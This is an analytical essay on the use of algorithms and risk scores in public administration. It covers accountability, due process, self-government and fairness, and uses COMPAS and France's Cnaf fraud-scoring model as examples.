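Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms can reduce or even eliminate cognitive biases because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. But he accepts that they can reproduce discrimination, either from their data or from the outcome they are designed to predict. Removing nationality from the file doesn't solve this if the model can infer it from an address. The argument here is only that people can find and reduce a program's unfairness more easily than a caseworker's,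 whatever the limits on how fair a score can be.

Coglianese and Lai think automation could make government more accountable, because a machine-learning system can't work until somebody states its goal in mathematical terms. The US Congress can be much vaguer when it delegates power to an agency. The Constitution requires it to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions, but courts have accepted "public interest, convenience, and necessity". However, the legislature benefits from a mathematical goal only if it knows how the developer turned "public interest" into a number.

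Correctability means little in practice unless the law gives outsiders access. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, test results and version history. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its systems properly, rather than on its general expertise.

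These proposals would matter most for language models. Nobody can determine such a model's reasons for a ruling from a list of weights, and changing its instructions may have unintended effects. But an auditor can still test it by submitting the same appeal under a different name, which isn't possible with a human referee.

### Output legitimacy

Even a consistent, accurate and correctable program faces the objection that nobody elected it. One reply appeals to output legitimacy, the claim to obedience that a government earns by good results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf contrasted it with input legitimacy, which a decision has because it reflects what the people want. Democracies normally rely on both. Voters may choose a party because it promises to reduce child poverty and later judge it by whether fewer children are poor, without having voted on the benefit formula.

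Some legal scholars have used this distinction to present algorithms as a remedy for populism. In their account, populists treat the will of the majority as the only source of authority, and in office they tend to weaken parliaments, civil liberties and the protection of minorities. These scholars therefore welcome policymaking that doesn't have to cater to voters' irrational and harmful concerns. They would judge a policy by whether it protects rights and whether its results fit the reasons politicians gave for it.

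An algorithm could help by connecting the reasons given for a policy to its likely results. Suppose a government promises to deport more people while sending nobody back to torture. A model trained on past decisions might estimate how many of those deported under the new criteria would be at risk of torture. Voters who supported the policy might change their minds when they saw the estimate, and a politician who had called the danger imaginary would have to justify that claim.

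This version of the argument sets strict conditions. Parliament must decide which questions to hand to an algorithm, and must be able to inspect the source code and challenge the results. Citizens must learn enough about the technology to follow the debate, and must have a right to an explanation. The algorithm must never choose the goals. Proponents also reject rule by experts alone because they think that, like populism, it suppresses political disagreement. They want forums where citizens can discuss policy openly.

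Even so, it takes only a few steps to get from output legitimacy to a low opinion of participation:

1. A decision is good if it protects rights or improves people's lives, whatever procedure produced it.
2. Experts can measure that improvement without asking the public again.
3. Voters often want something other than the option that scores best. By this measure their influence causes errors, and if the errors mostly run in one direction, participation is biased.
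4. Consultation takes time, during which people go without the better policy, so participation is slow.
5. The people who take part tend to be those with the most to gain or lose, so an organised group can capture the process.
6. An algorithm can find the best-scoring option without these costs. Participation therefore has to earn its place by improving the score.

Caputo's American example of the delay is the federal limit on fine-particle air pollution, a single number that took the government three years to revise. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page preamble where the law calls for a "concise general statement". Caputo blames accumulated procedural requirements, which litigation by affected parties has made heavier. He thinks AI could help agencies get through the comments and help the public examine the decision, and he doesn't conclude that the government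 should stop listening. One rule on air pollution can't show whether consultations in general are slow or unrepresentative, which is an empirical question.

People's reluctance to be judged by machines can also look like a bias. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) discuss people who prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better at forecasting or pursuing a specified goal. This preference is a mistake if a good result is all that matters, but a claimant who wants a person to hear her out may care about how the government treats her as well as about the result.

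The argument depends most on its claim that experts can measure a good result without asking the public again. For the benefits authority whose claimants all score 0.7, the right decision depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A voter who wants to keep paying benefits may understand the data perfectly, and an official can call her biased only if someone has already decided how bad each error is. If a vendor decided, "biased" only means that she disagrees with the vendor. If parliament decided after a public debate, the algorithm is carrying out a democratic choice, and the standard for judging voters itself came from public participation.

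The argument is stronger where voters are wrong about facts. Data can correct the belief that half of all claimants cheat when one in fifty does, but not the view that no saving justifies evicting an honest family.

The people who run the algorithm must also be less open to capture than the public process it replaces. Coglianese and Lai say that algorithms themselves pose no risk of corruption, as long as their operators act responsibly and answer to the public. The allegations against the managers of Albania's digital agency show why that condition matters.

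### What would defeat the case

Defenders of algorithmic judgement acknowledge its limits and risks. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to decide case by case, and to automate only if the task meets the basic preconditions for machine learning and the tool would demonstrably improve on current practice. A list of human failings can't show that a particular tool meets these conditions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues admit that the way governments and companies now apply algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination.

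The consistency argument fails if a tool's uniform error is larger than the officials' scattered errors. If a program gave every robber in the earlier example eight years instead of five, it would have no noise, but its mean squared error would be 9, compared with 4 for the two judges who disagreed. It would also make the same mistake in every court in the country.

Accuracy is easier to test, and some tools have done badly. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 variables, which the company doesn't disclose. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicted no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This is strong evidence against buying COMPAS, although we can infer little from it about the model in the New York study. The case for algorithms would fail more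 generally if better predictions rarely led to better decisions once officials used them.

The relevant evidence of correctability is how long known faults remain in use. A program that an engineer could fix in a day is no better than a prejudiced caseworker if the agency hides the fault or defends it in court for years.

The output-legitimacy argument would be seriously weakened if the people affected regularly noticed harms that the official measures missed. Boston's bus plan met the school district's goals but still angered families. The algorithm's defenders can call that reaction irrational if families were merely attached to the old timetable, but if the new start times clashed with parents' work shifts, the families knew about a harm that nobody had put into the model.

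## The case for keeping judgement with officials, judges and citizens

Boston's families could protest because they knew what the new timetable would do to them, but people who lose money because of an algorithmic tool often can't find out what went wrong. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) gives an example based on the program Colorado used to decide who got food stamps and other benefits. A sixty-year-old woman tells a caseworker that she has lost her apartment, spent two weeks at her sister's and now lives on the street. Federal law treats people as homeless even if they have a temporary place to stay, which can increase their food stamps. The caseworker picks her living situation from a list and must also enter whether she is a "beggar", a question no federal or state policy required. The program classifies her as not homeless, and the caseworker accepts the result.

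Four things may be wrong here. Nobody can tell the woman why she was refused. Nobody with the power to help has considered her circumstances. The program may be applying a rule that no legislature or agency ever adopted. And the caseworker, who heard the whole story, hasn't exercised any judgement and may eventually forget how. Critics often treat these complaints as one, but they have different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer another.

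### Answerability

The argument from answerability has four steps:

1. When the state takes something from a person, or refuses her something she has a legal claim to, it owes her reasons.
2. The reasons must come from someone she can question, and whom others can blame or punish if the reasons are bad.
3. Nobody can hold a program to account in this way, and officials who follow one often can't explain its results.
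4. Officials who rely on a result that none of them can explain therefore wrong her, even if the result is correct.

In American law this argument belongs to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. An agency must normally tell a person what it intends to do and why, and let them respond before an impartial decision-maker. Citron found automated benefits systems failing at both notice and hearings. In 2005 one Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices in six months about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Caseworkers couldn't trace the errors because the system's designers had left out an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. At a hearing, the officer may presume that the computer is right, and courts don't disqualify officers for trusting computers too much, as they do for having a financial interest in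 the case.

Claimants could challenge that presumption by calling an expert to explain the code, but courts would probably think this too expensive. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they have decided how much procedure to require by weighing what the person stands to lose, how far the extra procedure would reduce errors, and what it would cost. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to discover that the program wrongly excludes people who have stayed with relatives, and the woman is losing $600 a year. A court that considered only her case would refuse to require the expert. But if the same fault affects 900 claimants, correcting it is worth $540,000 a year to them, and the agency pays the expert only once. Citron therefore wants courts to count every case the program will decide. Coglianese and Lai cite the same advantage of a shared program, that one correction fixes many cases, as a reason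 to automate.

A hearing is also of little use if nobody there understands the tool. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a poorly trained public employee who ranks job applicants with software that her managers encourage her to use. If a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she can honestly say that the ranking seemed the best guide in the time she had. This answer is unsatisfactory because, unknown to her, the software is unsuited to that post. Her managers, who created the situation, may not owe the applicant any explanation. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, similarly observe that staff usually remain responsible for their decisions after a tool arrives, but in most cases had no say in whether to adopt it.

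Some decision-makers benefit from this confusion. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She fills a committee with colleagues who she knows agree with her, then tells the angry specialists that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by comparison with money laundering. A person launders her agency if she:

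- is morally responsible for some matter,
- gives another person, body or process a part in causing the outcome,
- presents it as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable,
- thereby obscures her own part, and
- as a result fails to account for something she should answer for.

The last condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. A chair who sets up a committee because she believes departments should be democratic has to explain only that choice, even if she can guess how the committee will vote.

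Rubel and colleagues' main public example is Houston's school district, which set out in 2012 to dismiss its least effective teachers. It scored teachers with a company's secret method, based on their pupils' annual test results, and in the first three years it removed 20% to 25% of those rated ineffective. The district told teachers that it wouldn't correct a mistake in one person's score, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis and other teachers' scores might change. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, although the American Statistical Association had pointed out that, in most studies, teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. Rubel and colleagues report that a federal court agreed with the teachers that the district had violated their right to due process.

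Rubel and colleagues contrast the Houston case with that of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge who sentenced Loomis mentioned his COMPAS risk score but also gave other reasons, including his conduct under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence on that basis and said courts must have independent reasons to support any use of the score. Rubel and colleagues think this kept responsibility with the judge. But they admit that the judge may have been confabulating, and that the score may have influenced him more than his stated reasons suggest.

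The best reply to the argument from answerability is that human reasons can be rationalisations, and nobody can inspect an official's mind for the real ones. This is convincing against the claim that people reveal the true causes of their decisions. But a stated reason is useful even if it came after the decision. When a judge says that a defendant broke the terms of his supervision, an appeal court can check whether he did and whether the law allows a longer sentence for it. If the judge is lenient with the next defendant who does the same, a lawyer can ask why.

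The objection leaves room for automation when officials can answer for the tool. They can do so if they understand the rule it applies, can correct its results and will take the blame for them. The lawyers who developed the due-process argument mostly want conditions of this kind. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) would let regulators test scoring systems and give people a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on their scores. *The Automated Administrative State*, which Citron wrote with Ryan Calo, argues against denying agencies modern technology, but says they should adopt a tool only if it strengthens their legitimacy.

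### The individual case

Aristotle observed that laws have to be general, so they sometimes give the wrong result in a case lawmakers didn't foresee. He called correcting such results equity. For example, a rule that fines claimants for reporting their wages late would fine a woman who reports hers two weeks late because her son has died. The agency can add an exception for bereavement, but the next claimant may be late because a violent husband hid her letters. Justice can depend on facts that nobody anticipated, and a rule-based program or risk score uses only the facts that somebody chose to record. Unless a person can depart from the result, some people will be treated unjustly. Discretion also allows for mercy, because an officer may know every fact, agree that the rule applies, and still think the bereaved mother has suffered enough.

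Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection to how tools treat individuals. *Against Predictive Optimization* criticises the use of machine learning to predict what a person will do and to make decisions about her on that basis. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, but not if it admits everyone above a fixed test score or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers. The researchers identified 47 likely examples of the practice from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight in detail. They raise seven objections to the practice and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases.

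One objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because her family is moving to another city. Extra teaching would help only the first, and a tutor could find this out by asking. Similarly, a model that ranks defendants by their risk of missing court doesn't identify which of them would turn up if the court sent a reminder. Decisions can also change the outcome being predicted. Setting a higher bail, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Kleinberg and others have argued that many policy problems need only a prediction, just as a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues found no real case where the decision had so little effect on the outcome.

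They also doubt that anyone can predict individual lives very accurately. Some crimes are spur-of-the-moment acts, and models of who will miss court can put defendants with the same true risk into very different categories. Their other objections are that:

- developers predict something measurable, such as arrests, in place of what matters;
- the data often come from a different population;
- error rates differ between groups;
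- a proper appeals process uses up much of the promised saving;
- people change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues show how these problems combine by imagining a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score, expecting 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences. Neighbourhood and wealth turn out to predict accidents, so some families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail can appeal, but they don't know what counted against them. Wang and colleagues think most real uses of such tools have similar drawbacks, which people have got used to. They want developers to have to show that a tool is harmless before anyone uses it. The 2023 draft of their paper calls such tools "presumptively illegitimate", while the summary of the 2024 version says more cautiously that their problems cause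 them to fail on their own terms.

The seven objections make a strong case against many risk scores but a weak one for official discretion. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy and biased, and note that simple hand-calculated formulas are about as accurate as machine learning in a range of tasks. A government could agree with all seven objections, replace its risk score with a published points system, and give its officials no more freedom than before.

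Discretion also leaves room for prejudice, since an officer who can excuse the bereaved mother may be quicker to excuse people like herself. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher reports a version of this objection from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that privileged people may prefer human officials because they expect those officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own prejudices into a tool.

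Adensamer and colleagues distinguish the "retail bias" of individual officials from the "wholesale bias" of a tool. If fifty officers handle 200 claims each, one prejudiced officer can treat at most 200 people unfairly, while a biased program could affect all 10,000. But if all fifty officers share the prejudice, the harm could be just as widespread and harder to detect.

Officials who show mercy therefore need supervision. An agency can require its staff to record why they made each exception, then check who benefits. A good reason for excusing one bereaved parent is presumably a good reason for excusing the next, so the agency can add it to the rules. But the agency would learn of that reason only if someone listened to the first such parent and had the power to help her.

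### Self-government

Colorado's programmers changed more than 900 rules when they translated the state's benefits policy into code, according to Citron. Many of the changes may have been mistakes, but they still determined what people received. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but nobody outside the project could see these changes to comment on them. Automation can also influence which policies an agency considers. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts, where computer specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

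The philosopher Cristina Lafont explains in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) why bypassing the public would matter even if the rules turned out well. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, accept the laws they must obey as at least reasonable.
2. They can't study every question, so they often have to defer to others.
3. This is compatible with self-government as long as they can demand reasons, object and get a decision reconsidered. If they simply have to obey, their deference is blind.
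4. An arrangement that promises better policies in return for blind deference therefore sacrifices self-government.

Lafont, who supports deliberation, calls such arrangements shortcuts. She criticises treating a majority vote as the end of the argument, and leaving decisions to experts or to a randomly selected assembly of citizens. If a hundred people spend several weekends studying a question and change their minds, the millions who weren't there haven't heard the arguments and may still disagree. Giving the assembly the final say would force them to obey without persuading them.

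Some democratic theorists compare using an algorithmic tool to leaving a decision to experts, but argue that presumed objectivity makes the algorithm's result harder to dispute. People may argue with an economist because they know she has opinions, but if they think a program is neutral, they see nothing to argue about. These theorists also complain that legal remedies are individual. Data protection law may help a claimant challenge the refusal of her own claim, but it gives her and her neighbours no say in whether the agency should automate refusals.

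Danaher reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. His model is David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If government is legitimate because of its results, and some people are better at recognising good results, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because the people who must obey are owed reasons they can understand. Danaher makes a parallel argument about algorithms:

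1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where a program assigns goods to any free shelf, so that unrelated products sit side by side. The workers understand why this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the program. He fears that government could end up in the same position by adopting one useful system after another. He doesn't think it is enough for people to know a tool's general purpose. Taxpayers who know that a program looks for likely tax evaders still can't judge whether it uses acceptable factors. Trade secrecy, the complexity of machine learning and the way new programs are built on top of old ones make it difficult to tell them more.

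Even so, Danaher doesn't want governments to dismantle these systems. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, and that a tool might help an understaffed tax office or reduce discrimination, which could make some loss of participation worth accepting. Other philosophers question his argument's first premise, holding that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of officials' duties to the public.

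The most practical reply is that a legislature can authorise a tool, just as it authorises experts. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, although few voters could follow the calculations. This is compatible with Lafont's argument if citizens can reopen the question. But the authorisation has to cover the choices that matter. If a parliament approves "a system for detecting wrong claims" and leaves the threshold for flagging a claim to the vendor, no elected person has weighed the harm of flagging correct claims against the harm of missing wrong ones. A vote can also be poorly justified. In April 2019 Denmark's parliament approved automated decisions about job seekers, although a pilot had shown no effect on officials' decisions.

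This objection also supports officials less than it appears to. Caseworkers are unelected, and citizens never voted on how much doubt a caseworker needs before she stops a payment. If a legislature debated that threshold in public and wrote it into a tool, citizens would have more control than when each officer sets her own. Someone who wants more self-government may therefore want officials to have less discretion, whereas the argument from mercy recommends giving them more.

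### Moral skill and responsibility

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has used the term "moral deskilling" for the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice. By this argument, officials who follow a tool stop practising the skill of judging cases well, which includes noticing what matters in someone's story and weighing one harm against another. They will then lack that skill when the tool fails or an unusual case arrives. A related worry is that officials will stop feeling responsible for decisions that no longer seem to be theirs.

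The evidence that people pay too little attention to automated systems is much stronger than the evidence that they lose moral skill. Adensamer and colleagues describe a 2008 laboratory experiment in which participants diagnosed faults with the help of a system that had previously worked well. When it gave bad advice, all of them had checked it at least somewhat less carefully than they should have. But people can be careless during an experiment without having lost any ability. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test officials' unaided judgement before and after years of using the tool, and preferably compare the results with those of colleagues who never had it.

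Citron predicted that staff might lose the ability to check a computer, citing Australian guidance that people who see themselves as mere data processors lose the motivation to learn the rules. This is plausible, but it concerns knowledge of the rules more than moral judgement, for which the argument remains conjecture. The argument also depends on officials doing what the tool recommends. In research cited by Adensamer and colleagues, the sociologist Angèle Christin found that managers in criminal courts and web newsrooms praised the new tools, but staff avoided them as much as they could and relied on their own judgement.

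Defenders of automation can reply that agencies could keep officials in practice by having them decide a random sample of cases before seeing the tool's results. Comparing their decisions with those results would also help to find the tool's mistakes. Automating routine cases might leave more time for difficult ones, though an agency that bought the tool to cut staff is unlikely to use the time that way. And people's existing judgement may not be very good, as the wide variation in the Polish exam candidates' sentences suggests.

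### If the tool were perfectly accurate

Some of these objections depend on the tool making mistakes. A risk score that was never wrong would give every claim a probability of either 0 or 1. That would end the dispute about thresholds, because any threshold between 0 and 1 would select the same people. Wang and colleagues' doubts about predicting individual lives would no longer apply, and caseworkers would not need to look for unrecorded facts that might change the prediction.

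Even if an algorithm's records and predictions were perfectly accurate, officials and judges would still have to decide when to show mercy. If a bereaved mother reports her wages late, an accurate record of the delay doesn't settle whether to fine her. A court that knew for certain that a man would miss his trial would still have to choose between jailing him and sending someone to fetch him. Even if a perfect tool were defined as one that also makes these choices correctly, someone would have to say which choices were correct.

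If an algorithm made no errors, part of the due-process argument would fail, because under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* the value of extra procedure lies largely in the errors it prevents. People would still have a claim to reasons, since a woman whom the state rightly refuses may want to know why, if only to plan what to do next. Agency laundering would also still be possible. Rubel and colleagues point out that the department chair may have been right to abolish the subject but still hid her part in the decision.

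If the tool made no errors, the practical worry about officials losing skill would mostly disappear, since they would have no errors to catch. People would still have to decide what the tool should be used to achieve, and those who had never judged a difficult case might do this badly, though that is a further conjecture.

The argument from self-government would be the least affected. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose chief executive understands social questions better than anyone in the government. Her software follows sounder principles than the ones the government asked for, so the community is better off, but the officials who use it don't know what those principles are. Someone who judges governments only by their results, or "output legitimacy", has no reason to object. For Lafont, the citizens would still be obeying rules they had no chance to examine or reject. A legislature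 could remedy this by publishing the principles and putting them to a vote, though voters might choose worse ones.

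## Whether a risk score can be impartial

Risk scores make mistakes, so it matters who is harmed by those mistakes. People who call a score impartial may mean that it applies the same rule to everyone, that its errors fall equally on different groups, or that nobody's values influenced it. Values can enter when developers choose what the score should predict and which records to base it on, and when somebody decides what counts as a fair distribution of errors.

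### Choosing what to predict

Nobody has a complete list of crimes, so a developer who wants to predict crime has to predict something that officials recorded. COMPAS estimates whether a defendant will commit another offence within two years. Northpointe, which developed it, counted only offences that led to an arrest and a charge when it tested the score in 2009.

Most offences go unsolved. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. A burglar who is never caught goes into the data behind a risk score as someone who stayed out of trouble, and an innocent man whom the police arrest and charge goes in as an offender.

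Developers could often reasonably have chosen a different outcome to predict. Santa Clara County's housing tool predicts what a homeless person will cost public services, but Levy and colleagues mention another model that predicts who will return to a shelter. A man who never goes to hospital or jail but loses his room every winter might rank low on the first model and high on the second. Levy and colleagues point out that developers make policy when they pick the outcome if nobody has settled the aim beforehand.

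France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, also had to make this choice. Its 101 local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, and since January 2026 it has used a new risk score to help decide which of them to check. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the model is designed to identify households that have probably received at least €600 too much over six months. Benefits depend partly on what claimants declare, and Cnaf acknowledges that the rules are sometimes complicated and that mistakes happen. To establish that an overpayment was fraud, an official would also have to show that the claimant meant to deceive.

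The €600 figure affects who gets checked. If a household receives €80 a month, Cnaf can't overpay it by more than €480 in six months, so the household falls outside the target even if it is entitled to nothing. A family that lives mostly on benefits can pass €600 with one mistake on a form. Cnaf could have measured overpayments as a share of the benefit, or looked for households it was paying too little. Its checks sometimes lead to back payments, but the model doesn't rank households by how likely Cnaf is to owe them money.

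### How past enforcement shapes the records

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two districts commit a theft. The police patrol the northern district more heavily and catch 40% of its thieves, compared with 20% in the south. The records then list 80 thieves in the north and 40 in the south, and a model trained on them will rate northerners as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to steal.

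Testing the model on new arrests won't reveal the mistake, because they have the same fault as the training data. Chouldechova warns that fairness tests can mislead for this reason if the police catch offenders from one group more often. If the police also use the scores to decide where to patrol, they will make even more arrests in the north, and the new records will seem to confirm the model.

Welfare agencies have a better chance of avoiding this, because they know whom they checked. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 single parents and 10,000 couples, and overpays 1,000 in each group. It checks 30% of the single parents and finds 300 overpayments, and checks 10% of the couples and finds 100. If the developer treats the claimants it didn't check as correctly paid, the model will rate single parents as three times as risky. If the developer uses only the claimants who were checked, the rate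 is 10% in both groups and the bias disappears.

This correction works only if officials chose whom to check at random within each group. If they checked the single parents who looked most suspicious but chose couples at random, the records would still exaggerate the risk among single parents. The police can't make even this partial correction for arrests, since they have no list of everyone they might have caught.

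The total amount of detected fraud is a poor measure of how many people cheat. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million, although Cnaf made fewer checks than in 2024. Claimants may have cheated more, or Cnaf may have become better at choosing whom to check.

### The dispute over France's model

Cnaf tried to keep the most contentious information out of its new model. It left out nationality, gender, address, how often claimants log in to their accounts, and any earlier checks or disputes. It kept income, employment, the average amount of benefit received, and the number of times a household has moved on or off the minimum income benefit. Cnaf says it couldn't avoid using a claimant's economic situation. It has also published the code, including the weight of each factor.

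If a risk score leaves out a household's earlier checks, one check can't directly raise the score and lead to another. But leaving them out doesn't correct the bias in the training data if those data came from checks that officials had targeted. People with unstable incomes also have more changes to declare, and so more chances to make a mistake. A score that predicts overpayments accurately can therefore still result in inspectors checking mainly poor households.

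One of the remaining factors is whether a household has lowered the income figure on its declarations, which now arrive already filled in. According to minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee from October 2025, a household that lowers the figure by €150 on at least two declarations becomes 2.9 times as likely to be in the group the model targets. Such corrections are rare and usually wrong, so they help the model find overpayments. But correcting a real error in the government's figures also makes a claimant more likely to face an inspection.

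Fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the scoring in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more had joined them by January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says low income, unemployment and disability benefits raise a claimant's score, and that the national ombudsman has confirmed serious discrimination. It also says an internal Cnaf study from 2025 recognised discriminatory effects. In a later brief, La Quadrature du Net told the court the study covered both the new model and the 2018 model. This is one party's account, but if it is right, removing gender and nationality wasn't enough to prevent discrimination.

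Cnaf says the algorithm selected 6.5% (about 160,000) of the 2.5 million checks its staff made on documents or in person in 2024. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Cnaf confirmed that it had never audited its earlier model for bias, and the city of Rotterdam said it had never run a test for bias on its own. The challengers expected a hearing in spring 2026, and no ruling appears to be public yet.

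The alternative is to check people at random. In November 2025 a working group of Cnaf's ethics committee noted that the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models and select people at random, or at least to justify targeting very rigorously. Random checks would give everyone the same chance of an inspection and produce better data. But they would find fewer overpayments per check, so to recover the same sum, officials would have to disturb many more people who had done nothing wrong.

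### The COMPAS dispute

Even with perfect records, people can disagree about what would make a risk score's errors fair. The best-known disagreement began in May 2016, when ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. ProPublica treated scores above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as high risk and counted a new arrest as reoffending.

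| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| High risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. So it tended to overestimate the risk for black defendants and underestimate it for white ones.

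Northpointe replied that a high score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. The table also supports this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants whom COMPAS rated as high risk reoffended. ProPublica answered that the results looked very different to the people the tool had wrongly classified.

The two sides were answering different questions. One was how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend, which is what a judge reading the score wants to know. The other was how likely the tool is to rate a defendant as dangerous when he will not reoffend, which matters more to that defendant.

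Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she allowed for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica also mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The 63% and 59% are therefore probably too high. But the error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

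### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that satisfies Northpointe's standard will generally fail ProPublica's. Her proof uses four quantities, which an analyst can calculate separately for each group:

- $p$, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
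- $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk.
- $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool rates as high risk.

In a group of $N$ people, $Np$ reoffend, and the tool correctly flags $Np(1-FNR)$ of them. Correct flags make up a share $PPV$ of all flags, so for each correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by $N(1-p)$, the number of people who don't reoffend, gives

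$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a $PPV$ of 0.6 and an $FNR$ of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

- With a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 325 of them. It also wrongly flags about 217 of the other 500, which is 43%.
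- With a base rate of 0.3, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 195 of them. It also wrongly flags 130 of the other 700, which is 19%.

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. If a flag added a year to a sentence, people in that group who won't reoffend would serve about three months more, on average, than people in the other group who won't reoffend.

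An authority could equalise the error rates instead. Suppose it sets the false positive rate at 30% in both groups and still misses 35% of reoffenders in each. In the group with the higher base rate, it would flag 325 reoffenders and 150 other people, so 68% of its flags would be correct. In the other group, it would flag 195 reoffenders and 210 others, so only 48% would be correct. Judges would have to remember that a flag was less likely to be correct for defendants in the second group.

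One way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each group, but then two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race. Another is to keep flags equally reliable and accept that the tool will miss more reoffenders in one group. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate this way would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders.

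The theorem doesn't determine which measure should take priority or explain why the base rates differ. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the apparent conflict comes from the records. Better predictions also narrow the gap in false positive rates, so the theorem doesn't justify every gap. With a $PPV$ of 0.9 in the example above, those rates would be about 7% and 3%. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool never wrongly flags anyone.

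The formula also gives no reason to prefer human judgement, because it uses only counts of people and so applies to any method of sorting them into high and low risk. A judge who jails the defendants she thinks will reoffend can't make all these measures equal either when the base rates differ, unless her predictions are perfect. The selective labels problem also makes her errors harder to count.

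### Ranking people for scarce help

In bail and sentencing, a tool's errors usually harm the people it wrongly flags, but when the government allocates a benefit such as housing, they harm the people it ranks too low. Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that even if every assessment is correct, the method of ranking affects which groups get help.

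They compare two methods. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets a place before anyone in the next. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places. They apply both to shelter data from a large North American city, with families as the top category and single adults below them. There were enough homes for 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people.

Neither method used refugee status. But refugees were more likely to be in families, so under strict ranking 5.5% of refugees would get a home, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. An official might regard this gap of about one percentage point as trivial, but to a homeless person who isn't a refugee, it would look as if refugees had a 26% better chance. When Moon and Guha gave families 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the relative gap fell to 13%.

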